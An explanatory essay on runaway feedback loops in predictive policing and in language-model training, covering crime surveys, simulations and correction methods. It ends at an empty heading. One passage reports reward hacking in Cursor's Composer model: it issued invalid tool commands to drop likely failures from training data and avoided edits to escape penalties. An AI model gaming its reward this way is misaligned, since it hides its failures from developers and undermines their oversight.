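# Detecting runaway feedback loops with data the system did not generate

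## Why a system's own records cannot reveal its errors

Many automated systems form feedback loops, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from. Police patrol the streets that a crime-forecasting program selects, and the crimes they find there go into its next forecast. Lenders see repayments only from people they lent to, and companies now train language models partly on text that earlier models wrote.

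*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes police who spend 90 per cent of their time in district A and 10 per cent in district B, although both have the same amount of crime. If a day's patrol in either district has a one-in-five chance of finding a crime, an officer will record about 180 crimes in 900 days in A and about 20 in 100 days in B. These records match a forecast that 90 per cent of crime will occur in A. Another 1,000 days at the same split would double the number of records but leave the ratio at about nine to one, so the forecast would seem better supported without being any more accurate.

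The crimes in that log are discovered incidents, which police recorded because they were present to see them. Reported incidents are those that a victim or witness brought to the police. PredPol, the commercial forecasting system that Ensign and colleagues studied, used only these two kinds of crime data, so it forecast where incidents would be recorded. Records can differ from the base rate, which is the true frequency of an event in a population, whether or not anyone records it. In the example, the base rates are equal but the records differ ninefold.

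A runaway feedback loop carries a system's estimates away from the truth instead of correcting them. Ensign and colleagues used a simple urn model to show that this drift can end with every police patrol in one district. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) attributes this kind of loop to decisions that affect which cases enter the training data. Retraining on new data does not create the problem by itself. A lender, for example, sees repayment only from the applicants it accepts, so its records contain no evidence that its model was wrong about the refused applicants who would have repaid. If it could learn how every applicant would have repaid, there would be no loop of this kind.

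### Three tests for an outside signal

The remedy is an independent signal, meaning a measurement of the quantity of interest that the system's outputs do not influence. How useful a proposed signal is depends on whether the system's outputs can change it, whether it measures the right quantity in the right population, and whether it is current.

Calls from residents are fairly independent of patrols, since people can call the police without an officer nearby. Ensign and colleagues treat reported incidents as outside the loop for this reason, but concede that assuming patrols have no effect on reporting is a strong assumption. Even if it holds, calls can measure the wrong thing, because reporting varies by area and by type of crime. For example, a drug sale is less likely to be reported than a burglary because neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to call.

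A bank that once lent to every applicant for six months has repayment records that no scoring model shaped. They measure what the bank wants to predict, in the population it serves. But if those six months fell in 2015, the records are out of date, because borrowers then had different jobs and paid different interest rates. A video site's viewing figures from this morning are current and measure what the site wants to predict, but its own recommender chose what people saw first.

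There is also a tradeoff between keeping a measurement free of the system's influence and keeping it current. The surest way to prevent that influence is to take the measurement before the system exists, but it then becomes more out of date every year.

### How a language model's outputs return to its training

A language model's outputs return to its training data by several routes and at different stages of training. Anthropic's notice on model training describes two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which is split into short chunks called tokens. Post-training then makes the model useful and safe, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples of the output the developer wants.

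Post-training also uses preference data, which are human ratings of outputs or choices between them, to train a model towards what people favour. People cannot rate every answer, so developers use the data to train a reward model, a second model that scores each answer by predicting how much people would like it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version, which Meta used for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. If one answer's score exceeds another's by d, the reward model puts the probability that people prefer it at 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's actual choices. In reinforcement learning, the language model then produces answers, receives scores for them and shifts towards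 whatever scores well.

Web text is the oldest route by which model output returns to training data. People paste model answers into blogs, forums and code repositories, and crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, collect them with everything else. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected up to May 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, gives a crawling period of March 2024 to July 2026, all after chatbots came into wide use.

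*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining a deployed model on data that includes its own outputs can make it more useful while also amplifying its biases. The amplification stays bounded when the outputs keep roughly the same proportions as the data. If 60 per cent of sentences about nurses use "she", a model that always picks the more likely word writes "she" every time and pushes the next dataset above 60 per cent, while one that picks words in proportion leaves the figure about the same. People also shape the next dataset by choosing what to post. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) treats that choice as a hidden reward, because users are more likely to share a travel plan that works and the next model therefore learns from better plans. The paper warns that developers have little control over such a reward, which nobody explicitly specified.

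Microsoft (2026) pre-trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, used no text that language models had generated for the purpose, and made "an effort to avoid and remove AI-generated content" in the material it collected. It gives no figure for how much of that content remained, and its crawl ran from February 2024 to December 2025. Models also had some part in selecting the data, since Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) lists quality classification of pre-training data among the uses of synthetic data (data that a model generates).

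Fine-tuning can use generated answers directly, without collecting them from the web. A developer has an existing model write answers, filters them, and trains the next model to imitate those that remain. This is the simplest form of self-consumption, which means training a model on outputs from itself or its predecessors. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists the Gemini 3 family as a source for the Gemini 3 Pro models, and Anthropic reports using its own unreleased models. Microsoft, although strict about pre-training, states that models generated all the answers it used for supervised fine-tuning because human annotators could not supply enough.

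When model output is filtered before training, a program that checks a proof or runs code adds information the model did not have, but a model grading another model's essay may add very little. Without new information from outside, repeatedly training a model on its own output risks model collapse, in which it loses rare content and later overall quality. Researchers have produced this collapse in experiments.

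User ratings return to training as preference data. OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and excludes business customers' data by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user rates a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may use the whole conversation, even if that user has opted out. Since new terms took effect in October 2025, Anthropic has trained on consumer chats and coding sessions where users allow it. It keeps that material for up to five years, so a conversation with a 2025 model could help train one in 2030.

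Human ratings depend on the model, though they look independent, because people can rate only the answers they were shown. A better answer that the model never produced gets no rating, just as a crime that nobody saw is not recorded. Also, if business customers are opted out by default, the ratings mostly reflect what consumers like.

The tightest loop is reinforcement learning on live conversations. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, updates its coding model Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it. A full cycle takes about five hours. For its earlier code-completion model, Tab, Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to release a version and gather the next round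 of data.

The Tab results show how hard such records can be to interpret. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If that is a relative rise, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users probably benefited, because they had fewer bad suggestions to dismiss. But the record contains no data on the suggestions the new model withheld, some of which users would have wanted.

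Microsoft uses live conversations more indirectly. It used logs from its consumer assistant Copilot as starting points for reinforcement learning, context in fine-tuning and data for reward models, but it did not train the new model to copy Copilot's replies. Those replies still influence the new model, because a user's third question depends on the two answers before it.

Most of these admissions exist because the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the template for this summary covers user data and synthetic data but asks for different levels of detail depending on the source, to protect trade secrets. OpenAI and Microsoft both answered "No" when asked whether they had trained the model on users' interactions with that same model, and "Yes" when asked about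 interactions with their other products. Anthropic answered "Yes" to both. The first question is easy to misread because a new model has had few users of its own, so a "No" rules out little, and the loop runs through conversations with earlier models.

None of the four companies' summaries gives the share of training text that models wrote. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries by December 2026, and none for 46 other models that the lab believes need one. The lab graded the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 at D+ each for usefulness. The routes are in use, but their relative size is unknown outside the companies.

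### Detecting a loop and correcting it

Suppose a yearly survey finds equal crime in districts A and B. This would show that the log's nine-to-one ratio is wrong as a measure of crime, but it would not be enough to correct the forecasts, because a program that allocates patrols every day needs daily data for each street, which the survey does not provide.

Ensign and colleagues correct the records using the share of patrols that each district received. They drop 90 per cent of the incidents that police discover in A and 10 per cent of those in B. This leaves 18 of the 180 records in A and 18 of the 20 in B, which restores the true ratio. Survey statisticians have long used a similar method, giving less weight to people they were more likely to sample. The incident log therefore contains usable evidence when it is combined with a record of where the police went.

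The repair works only if police spend some time in both districts and an hour of patrol turns up crime in proportion to how much there is. No weighting can recover incidents from a place that nobody visits. If the districts have equal crime but officers in A stop twice as many people per hour as officers in B, the corrected log will still show twice as much crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail once recorded incidents stop tracking true crime. A survey could reveal that failure, but it would not supply the weights needed to correct it.

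Meta's reward model scored version 12 of the company's chat model unusually well. On prompts from user traffic, it preferred version 12 to the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65. Meta then gave version 12 to a random group of users and compared them with a group that kept the existing model. Engagement depth, which measures how much people used the characters if they used them at all, fell by 2.9 per cent, and engagement breadth, roughly how regularly people came back, rose by only 0.05 per cent.

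The comparison with live users exposed the error but not its cause. To find the cause, Nie and colleagues looked at a second set of prompts, from internal testers, on which version 12's win rate under the reward model was only 43.7 per cent. They concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably, and they now aim for a win rate of about 60 per cent and treat 65 as a ceiling. Engagement recovered in the next three versions, but this is weak evidence that the ceiling was the reason, because there were only three and the ceiling was not tested against a comparison group. Engagement also measures only how much people use a model, and they may use one that does them little good.

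Cursor's engineers had to change the reward they used to train their model, Composer. They had been discarding any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which removed those failures from the data. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write. Monitoring showed the rate of edits falling steeply, and the engineers changed the reward to stabilise it.

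That falling curve came from the system's own records, so records can show that behaviour has changed. But calling the change an error required a judgement about what programmers want from a coding tool, because the curve did not show how often Composer should edit. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are live, since a reward that captures what users want leads by definition to a better model. In both of their examples, the reward did not capture what users wanted.

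## Crime and drug-use surveys as checks on police records

A victimisation survey estimates how much crime there is without using police records. Interviewers ask a random sample of households whether anyone there suffered a burglary, theft or assault in the past six or twelve months and, if so, whether the victim told the police. The answers give a victimisation rate, which is the share of people or households that suffered a crime in the period, and a reporting rate, which is the share of victims who told the police. Patrols do not affect whom the interviewers contact, so a burglary on a street that officers never visit is as likely to enter the survey as one on a street they visit every day.

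The US government's National Crime Victimization Survey found about 13.1 million property crimes in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*. Victims reported 30 per cent of them to the police, including 75 per cent of vehicle thefts, 41 per cent of burglaries and trespasses, and 25 per cent of other thefts. Dividing the number of reports by the reporting rate gives an estimate of the number of crimes, so 100 reports represent about 133 vehicle thefts or 400 other thefts. A forecasting program that counts every report once therefore gives each vehicle theft, on average, three times the weight of each other theft.

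Drug use usually has no victim to interview, so health surveys rely on what people say about their own behaviour. In the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a random sample of people report which illegal drugs they have taken recently.

### Rising reports and falling burglary in Portland

Police in Portland, Oregon, recorded more burglaries in 1973–74 than in 1971–72, although fewer took place. *Crime and Victimization in Portland* (Schneider, 1975) compared two surveys of the city, one by the Census Bureau covering July 1971 to June 1972 and one by the Oregon Research Institute covering May 1973 to April 1974. From the first survey to the second, burglary fell from about 151 per 1,000 households to just under 130, while the share that victims reported to the police rose from 50 to 71 per cent.

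Multiplying the burglary rate by the reporting rate gives the rate of burglaries reported to the police. This was about 76 per 1,000 households in the first period (151 × 0.50) and about 92 in the second (130 × 0.71). Reports rose by about a fifth while burglaries fell by about a seventh. A system trained on the police figures would have learned that burglary was increasing, and the next month's reports would have been consistent with that.

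The police may have caused some of the increase in reporting. During this period the city ran an anti-burglary programme that held neighbourhood meetings and encouraged residents to protect their homes. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice collection of programme evaluations, participating households were more likely than others to report burglaries. People who attend such meetings may have been keener to call the police anyway, so the programme may not explain the difference. Schneider warned that a programme of this kind could reduce crime but lose its funding because it appeared to increase crime.

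Calls from residents are less independent of the police than they look. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites Steven Levitt's finding from 26 large American cities that having 10 per cent more officers per head was associated with a small rise, 1.54 per cent, in the reporting rate for household larceny. Isaac also cites Matthew Desmond and colleagues, who estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police beat a man named Frank Jude. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols do not change reporting, which may be reasonable in an ordinary month but badly wrong after an event like the Jude beating.

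### Drug use and drug records in Oakland

Few people call the police about drug use, so drug records depend heavily on where officers look. In 2016 the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac used a health survey to check the drug records of Oakland, California. According to Whitcher's *Quantifying Injustice*, they began with a synthetic population, a list of imaginary residents whose characteristics match those of the real city. Each resident had a gender, age, race, household income and home location, based on the 2010 census.

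Lum and Isaac then used the 2011 drug-use survey to estimate the probability that a person with a given profile had taken illegal drugs in the past year. They randomly marked each imaginary resident as a user with that probability. If the estimate for a profile was 15 per cent, about 15 in every 100 residents with that profile were marked as users, wherever in Oakland they lived.

Next they divided the city into squares 150 metres wide and compared the estimated number of drug users in each with police records from 2010. Estimated drug use was spread across the city and varied mainly with population density. Recorded drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, where there were about 200 times as many as elsewhere. These neighbourhoods had more non-white and low-income residents than the rest of the city.

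To see what a forecasting program would do with such records, Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm that PredPol's founders had published. Isaac gives its formula for the expected rate of crime in square n on day t:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is a steady background rate that the program estimates from the square's past records. The sum adds a temporary increase for every earlier crime in the square, where tᵢ is the day of that crime. The increase starts at θω and fades at a speed set by ω. If ω is 0.1 per day, it halves about every seven days. Over time each crime adds θ in total, so θ is the predicted number of further crimes that one crime sets off. Seismologists use similar formulas for earthquake aftershocks. Every term comes from recorded crime, so unrecorded drug use in a square cannot raise its forecast.

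Lum and Isaac produced a forecast for each day of 2011 and noted which squares the algorithm selected for extra patrols. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, reports that almost all of these squares were in lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at about one and a half times the white rate. Estimated drug use was similar in all three groups, though slightly higher among white residents, at just over 15 per cent.

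In this first run, the extra patrols discovered no additional crime. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added a 20 per cent chance that police would discover additional crime in a selected square on a given day. The algorithm then became increasingly confident that crime was concentrated in the squares it had already selected. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* points out that this result does not depend on the drug-use survey, because the loop would make even representative records unrepresentative. Lum and Isaac needed the survey to argue that the records were misleading to begin with. They chose the 20 per cent figure themselves, so the run shows how a runaway feedback loop could develop in Oakland but not how quickly it would.

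The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, noted that the study did not involve predictions PredPol had made. The company also objected that its product does not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. Lum and Isaac replied that their data included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest, and that they chose drug crime because they could compare it with health surveys. They also pointed out that the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, had asked entrants in a forecasting competition to predict drug crime. Isaac added that journalists had uncovered emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict.

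These replies justify using drugs as a test case, but they do not show that burglary forecasts have the same fault. Burglary records depend more on victims' calls and less on where officers look, so they could be much more accurate. Lum and Isaac answered more generally that reporting by victims also varies between neighbourhoods and would distort the data in its own way, but their Oakland study had no evidence on that point.

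Other critics objected that people do not always take drugs where they live. HRDAG cites research finding that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs, and adds that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. This only partly answers the objection, because people who take drugs at nightclubs are not at home. But travel could explain a 200-fold difference in arrests only if very large numbers of people went to the same few neighbourhoods.

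A bigger weakness is that the survey did not measure drug use street by street. Lum and Isaac assumed that people in Oakland used drugs at the same rate as people elsewhere with the same demographic profile, so their method could not have found a local concentration of drug use that demographics did not explain, such as one around a drug market. This assumption partly explains the even spread on the map. The comparison between racial groups is stronger evidence because the survey asked people of each race about their drug use directly.

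### Crimes that victims did not report in Bogotá

Researchers affiliated with PredPol published a field trial in 2018. Arrests were more frequent in the places the program selected, but similar or lower once the researchers adjusted for the crime rate. That adjustment is reliable only if the crime figures are. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether crime figures would be good enough if they came only from victims' reports, not arrests.

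A survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce covered about 10,000 randomly selected people across all 19 of the city's urban districts. Depending on the district, between 5 and 18 per cent of residents had been the victim of a crime in the first half of 2014. The share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13 per cent in Usaquén to 33 per cent in Antonio Nariño and Usme.

Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes on a map of the city, matching each district's population and victimisation rate. They made a second dataset by keeping each crime with a probability equal to the local reporting rate. In Usaquén, for example, about 13 of every 100 crimes remained. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on 1,500 days of each dataset. For each of the next 189 days, the model selected the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime, which covered about 5.7 per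 cent of the city. The researchers repeated the whole simulation 50 times. Since they had created the crimes, they could check every selection against the true hot spots.

With complete data, the model gave each district about the right number of hot spots. With only reported crimes, it gave Usaquén 20.4 per cent of its true number, although Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the city. It gave Kennedy, where victims reported 28 per cent of crimes, 126.1 per cent of its true number, or an average of 3.3 squares too many each day. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where victims reported 15 per cent of crimes, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy to be selected as a hot spot. A much simpler model, which took a weighted average of each square's past crime, made similar errors, so replacing the algorithm would not have solved the problem.

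Different kinds of areas lost out in Bogotá than in Oakland. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and Akpinar and colleagues suggest that its residents reported less partly because burglary and theft made up a larger share of crime there. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a below-average reporting rate, at 17 per cent. The districts that received too many hot spots were middle class, working class or poorer. Low reporting can hide crime in rich areas as well as poor ones, and its effect on patrols is hard to predict without a survey.

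This simulation had no runaway feedback loop, and its errors did not grow, because patrols changed neither crime nor reporting. Ensign and colleagues prove that a system can avoid a runaway loop by ignoring discovered incidents, but their proof assumes that reported incidents reflect true crime. In Bogotá they do not, so breaking the loop would leave a stable error that new reports would keep confirming.

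### Why dividing by the reporting rate is not enough

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct the forecasts by dividing each square's forecast by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in many districts close to the true number. But the model could still pick the wrong squares within a district, because dividing all of their forecasts by the same number does not change their order.

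Suppose that one square in Usaquén had 20 crimes last month and another had 12. If victims report each crime with a probability of 13 per cent, we would expect 2.6 reports from the first square and about 1.6 from the second. With numbers this small, the quieter square will have at least as many reports as the busier one about 39 per cent of the time, by chance. If it has three reports and the busier one has two, dividing by 0.13 gives estimates of 23 and 15 crimes, which still rank the squares in the wrong order.

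Dividing by the reporting rate also magnifies chance differences most where reporting is lowest. One extra report adds nearly eight crimes to the estimate for a square in Usaquén, but only three in Usme. A few extra chance reports can therefore put a fairly quiet square in Usaquén into the city's top 50. This probably explains why, after the correction, squares there could be selected with less true crime than when the model had complete data.

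A proper correction would need a reporting rate for every square, which Akpinar and colleagues consider impossible to obtain in practice. If 50 squares are 5.7 per cent of the city, the city has almost 900 squares, and a sample of 10,000 people would include about 11 from each. At a victimisation rate of 12 per cent, only one or two of those 11 would be victims, too few to estimate a reporting rate reliably.

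Even the district figures are rough. If the chamber of commerce spread its sample evenly, it questioned about 526 people in Usaquén, of whom about 95 had been victims and about 12 had told the police. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for that 13 per cent reporting rate would then run from about 6 to 20 per cent. Dividing the number of reported crimes by 6 per cent gives an estimate of total crime more than three times as high as dividing it by 20 per cent.

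Another difficulty is that victimisation surveys usually record where people live, but police need to know where crimes happen. Someone who lives in Suba and loses a phone to a thief in Chapinero counts towards Suba's figures. Akpinar and colleagues treated the reporting rates as if they applied to the place of the crime, which was reasonable for a simulation but would be unsafe for allocating real patrols. The 1971–72 Portland survey did not record where crimes happened, and Schneider could compare the two periods only for the whole city.

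The American national survey is based on interviews with around 95,000 households, but its published reporting rates are only for the country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. Researchers can sometimes get more detail. Rezey and Lauritsen, in *Crime Reporting in Chicago*, used the survey's data on Chicago residents to compare survey and police figures for 1999 to 2018. But those figures cover a whole city over two decades, which is too coarse for directing patrols.

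Interviewing more people in selected areas is expensive but effective. The second Portland survey sampled some neighbourhoods at up to five times the normal rate so that they could be studied separately. For citywide estimates, Schneider counted each interview from those neighbourhoods as a fifth of an interview to keep them from dominating the result.

Police records may help researchers decide where to run surveys. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 1.8 million records from 1,058 small regions of Mexico City. The researchers' program groups regions whose records have similar patterns, such as the hours and days on which crimes occur, and looks for regions that differ from others in their group. An unusual region may have low reporting, or it may have different land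 use or less crime. The researchers say that telling these apart requires independent evidence such as a victimisation survey, and they propose using their method to choose where to investigate further.

### Mistakes in survey answers

Surveys also contain errors, but patrols do not cause most of them. In *Portland Forward Records Check of Crime Victims*, Schneider, Griffith and colleagues (1978) matched 212 incidents from the second Portland survey with police reports of the same events. The legal category was the same in both sources for 97 per cent of burglaries, 82 per cent of larcenies and 74 per cent of personal crimes. The victim's age, race, sex and education were not related to the amount of error, which is encouraging for comparisons between groups.

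Dates were much less reliable. People often remember a crime as more recent than it was, an error survey researchers call telescoping. In the matched sample, 22 per cent of the larcenies that victims placed within the survey period had happened before it began. An error of that size makes a survey overstate the true number of larcenies by 28 per cent (100 counted for every 78 that belong), unless people forget enough other larcenies to offset it. Interviewing the same household twice reduces the problem, because the interviewer can exclude crimes the household mentioned the first time.

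Schneider copied the Census Bureau's questions and procedures as closely as possible, so telescoping should have inflated burglary by a similar proportion in both Portland surveys. The fall between them is therefore more trustworthy than either figure alone. However, Schneider and colleagues later concluded that a single survey cannot measure trends within the period it covers, such as month-by-month changes, because people misplace crimes in time and forget older ones. This weakens Schneider's 1975 finding that short-term changes in official crime closely followed changes in the share of crimes that victims reported.

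The 1978 study could not measure how often victims forget crimes, since it began with crimes that people had mentioned to interviewers. To measure that, researchers would have to start from police files and see which victims failed to mention their crimes. Schneider and colleagues also could not find police records of some crimes that victims said they had reported. Those victims may have been mistaken, or the police may not have recorded the crimes. A survey's reporting rate is therefore the share of victims who say they told the police, and the share of crimes that enter police records may be lower.

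Surveys stop without funding, while police records accumulate as a by-product of police work. The Bureau of Justice Statistics published the full results of its 2024 victimisation survey in September 2025. The drug-use survey's future looked less certain after reports in 2025 of cuts to the team that runs it. A missed year would be difficult to reconstruct, because people who misdate a theft by several months are unlikely to accurately recall what happened two or three years ago.

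### Police officers who ignored the reporting rate

A good survey helps only if the people who use crime data take account of it. In the preliminary draft *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2026) tested this with 182 captains of the National Police of Colombia. The captains had served for 14 years on average, and a quarter had been station commanders immediately before the study.

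The captains saw the number of reports and the exact reporting rate for pairs of fictional neighbourhoods, and had to say which neighbourhood in each pair had more crime. Suppose neighbourhood A had 120 reports and a reporting rate of 75 per cent, while B had 100 reports and a rate of 50 per cent. A then had 160 crimes and B had 200, so B is the right answer even though A had more reports. The researchers removed all chance variation from the reports, so dividing by the rate always gave the right answer. The captains had a minute and an on-screen calculator for each decision, and would earn five dollars if they were right on a decision that the researchers picked at random.

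The captains were right 77 per cent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, when they had to adjust for the reporting rate. An earlier draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025), found that even captains who answered every arithmetic question correctly lost 29 percentage points of accuracy when an adjustment was necessary, so poor arithmetic does not explain the difference. About 30 per cent of the captains never adjusted, 20 per cent always did, and the rest sometimes did.

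In one decision, the captains could choose one piece of information to see besides the number of reports. The options were the reporting rate and demographic figures, such as average age or unemployment, that were unrelated to crime in the experiment. González and colleagues found that 36 per cent did not choose the reporting rate. These captains apparently did not see incomplete reporting as a problem.

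The researchers also created a feedback loop without a forecasting program. For some captains, one of two cities had higher reporting rates from the start, and choosing a city raised its reporting rate by 15 percentage points in the next round, much as extra patrols might reveal more crime. Although the two cities had the same underlying distribution of crime, 37 per cent of these captains settled into a self-reinforcing pattern of predicting more crime in the city with higher reporting, according to the 2025 draft.

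The researchers gave some captains recommendations from an algorithm that had already adjusted for the reporting rate, and told them about the adjustment. On average, these captains' accuracy did not improve. Captains who were already making the adjustment themselves tended to follow the algorithm, while those who ignored reporting rates tended to overrule it when it contradicted the raw count. A police department could therefore build survey results into its software correctly and still send patrols to the wrong places.

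The experiment was simpler than real police work. A real commander knows the area and has more than a minute to decide, but doesn't have an exact reporting rate for each neighbourhood, so the experiment was easier in that important respect. Captains whose most recent job involved analysing crime reports and assigning patrols were more likely to ask for the reporting rate than those from administrative posts. Experience with the data may have taught them to ask, or those jobs may have gone to officers who already understood the data better.

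## Simulations in which the true rate is known

A survey's estimate of the base rate always contains some error, because samples are small and people forget. In a simulation, researchers choose each district's crime rate themselves. They let a forecasting program send out patrols, add whatever the patrols find to the program's data, and repeat the cycle for hundreds of simulated days. They can then compare the program's final estimates with the rates they chose. Unlike a police force, they can also rerun the same period with one rule changed.

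Researchers must also choose how the simulated officers and residents behave, and if those choices are unrealistic, the simulated loop may not resemble a real one. In their Oakland simulation, for example, Lum and Isaac assumed a rate at which extra patrols would discover crime.

### Patrols that follow early luck

Ensign and colleagues' simplest model has one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a crime record from district A and each black ball for a record from district B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the patrol discovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

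Suppose the districts have equal crime. If the officer chose a district by tossing a coin each day, the urn would approach an even mix. When the officer draws from the urn instead, the mix still settles down, but at a random value. If the urn starts with m red balls and n black ones, A's long-run share x is a random draw from a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

x^(m−1) (1 − x)^(n−1)

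The crime rate does not appear in this formula. It affects how quickly records accumulate, but not where the split settles.

With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 20 per cent chance that one of two identical districts ends up with more than 90 per cent of the patrols. After the first recorded crime, the officer is twice as likely to return to that district the next day as to visit the other one. Each later record changes the split less as the urn fills, so the split settles at a level set by early luck. A larger starting archive reduces the role of luck but preserves any bias in it. If the urn starts with 90 red balls and 10 black ones, A's share will usually settle within six percentage points of 90 per cent.

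A slight difference in crime rates makes the long-run result more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the chance of discovering a crime is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100 per cent. Their goal is for each district's share of police to match its share of crime, which would give B about 52 per cent.

The proof describes the long-run limit but not how quickly the process approaches it, which can be extremely slowly. With rates this close, B's records must on average multiply about 2,000-fold before B has twice as many as A. If each district started with 100 records and a single officer made one patrol a day, that would take nearly 8,000 years. A program that discards old records can drift much faster, because new records do not have to outweigh an ever-growing archive.

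When Ensign and colleagues applied the urn to Oakland, they included forgetting by giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day. They compared the two areas with the most police drug records and started the urn with one ball per record, 609 for the first area and 379 for the second. They used Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use as the true rates, 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second. The first area should therefore have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols (3.69 / 6.51). Over 1,000 simulated days, its share of the patrols rose towards 100 per cent.

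### How calls from residents limit the error

Real systems usually also receive reported incidents. Let a and b be the true crime rates in A and B, and let w be the weight of reported incidents in the data, from 0 to 1. Ensign and colleagues assume that both discovered and reported incidents match the true rates. On average, each day then adds these amounts to the urn:

| Where the officer goes | Added to A's records | Added to B's records |
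|---|---|---|
| District A | a | wb |
| District B | wa | b |

A district with a patrol contributes both kinds of incident, while a district without one contributes only its reports. The split stops moving when A's share of the new records equals its share of the old ones. Writing that share as x and simplifying gives a quadratic equation:

(1 − w)(b − a)x² + ((1 − 2w)a − b)x + wa = 0

If the program uses only reports (w = 1), the solution is a / (a + b), which is the true share. If it uses only discovered incidents (w = 0), the solutions are 0 and 1, and the patrols move towards the district with more crime.

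For the two Oakland areas with equal weights (w = 0.5), the equation becomes −0.435x² − 2.82x + 1.845 = 0. Its only solution between 0 and 1 is 0.599, so the busier area ends up with 59.9 per cent of the patrols when it should have 56.7 per cent. This error is much smaller than in the version without reports, and slightly smaller than in the starting records, where the busier area had 61.6 per cent.

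Calls help more when the police records are badly skewed. Ensign and colleagues also compared the busiest area with a randomly chosen one that had only 7 police records but an estimated 2.36 drug-use incidents a day. The busiest area starts with 98.9 per cent of the two areas' records. It should get 61.0 per cent of the patrols, and by the same equation it ends up with 65.9 per cent.

The results depend heavily on the weights. If discovered incidents made up 90 per cent of the weight in the first comparison, the busier area's share would settle at 77.6 per cent. The results also depend on the assumption that residents report crime equally everywhere, which the surveys of Bogotá contradict.

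### Discarding records to repair the data

Ensign and colleagues apply their repair to the urn by having the officer who discovers a crime draw a second ball and add a new one only if the two colours differ. If A's current share is x, a day's chance of adding a red ball is the chance of going to A, times the chance of finding a crime there, times the chance that the second ball is black, or x × a × (1 − x). The chance of adding a black ball is (1 − x) × b × x. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a / b, so the new records have the right ratio even if the old ones do not.

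This correction wastes data when patrols are uneven. With 90 per cent of patrols in one of two equal districts, it discards 82 per cent of discovered incidents. With 99 per cent, it discards about 98 per cent, which leaves very little new evidence to correct a bad start.

Ensign and colleagues then tested the repair on PredPol's published algorithm. On each simulated day, the algorithm learned from the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a crime rate for each of two Oakland areas. The simulation sent police to one area, chosen at random with probability proportional to its predicted rate, and added what they found to the data. The researchers ran this year-long simulation 300 times.

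Without the repair, patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not approach the true share, even with a large number of reported incidents. When the researchers filtered the discovered incidents before giving them to the algorithm, the shares fluctuated around the correct values. The filter requires no change to the algorithm, so a police department could in principle apply it to software bought from a company that keeps its methods secret.

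### Patrols that prevent crime

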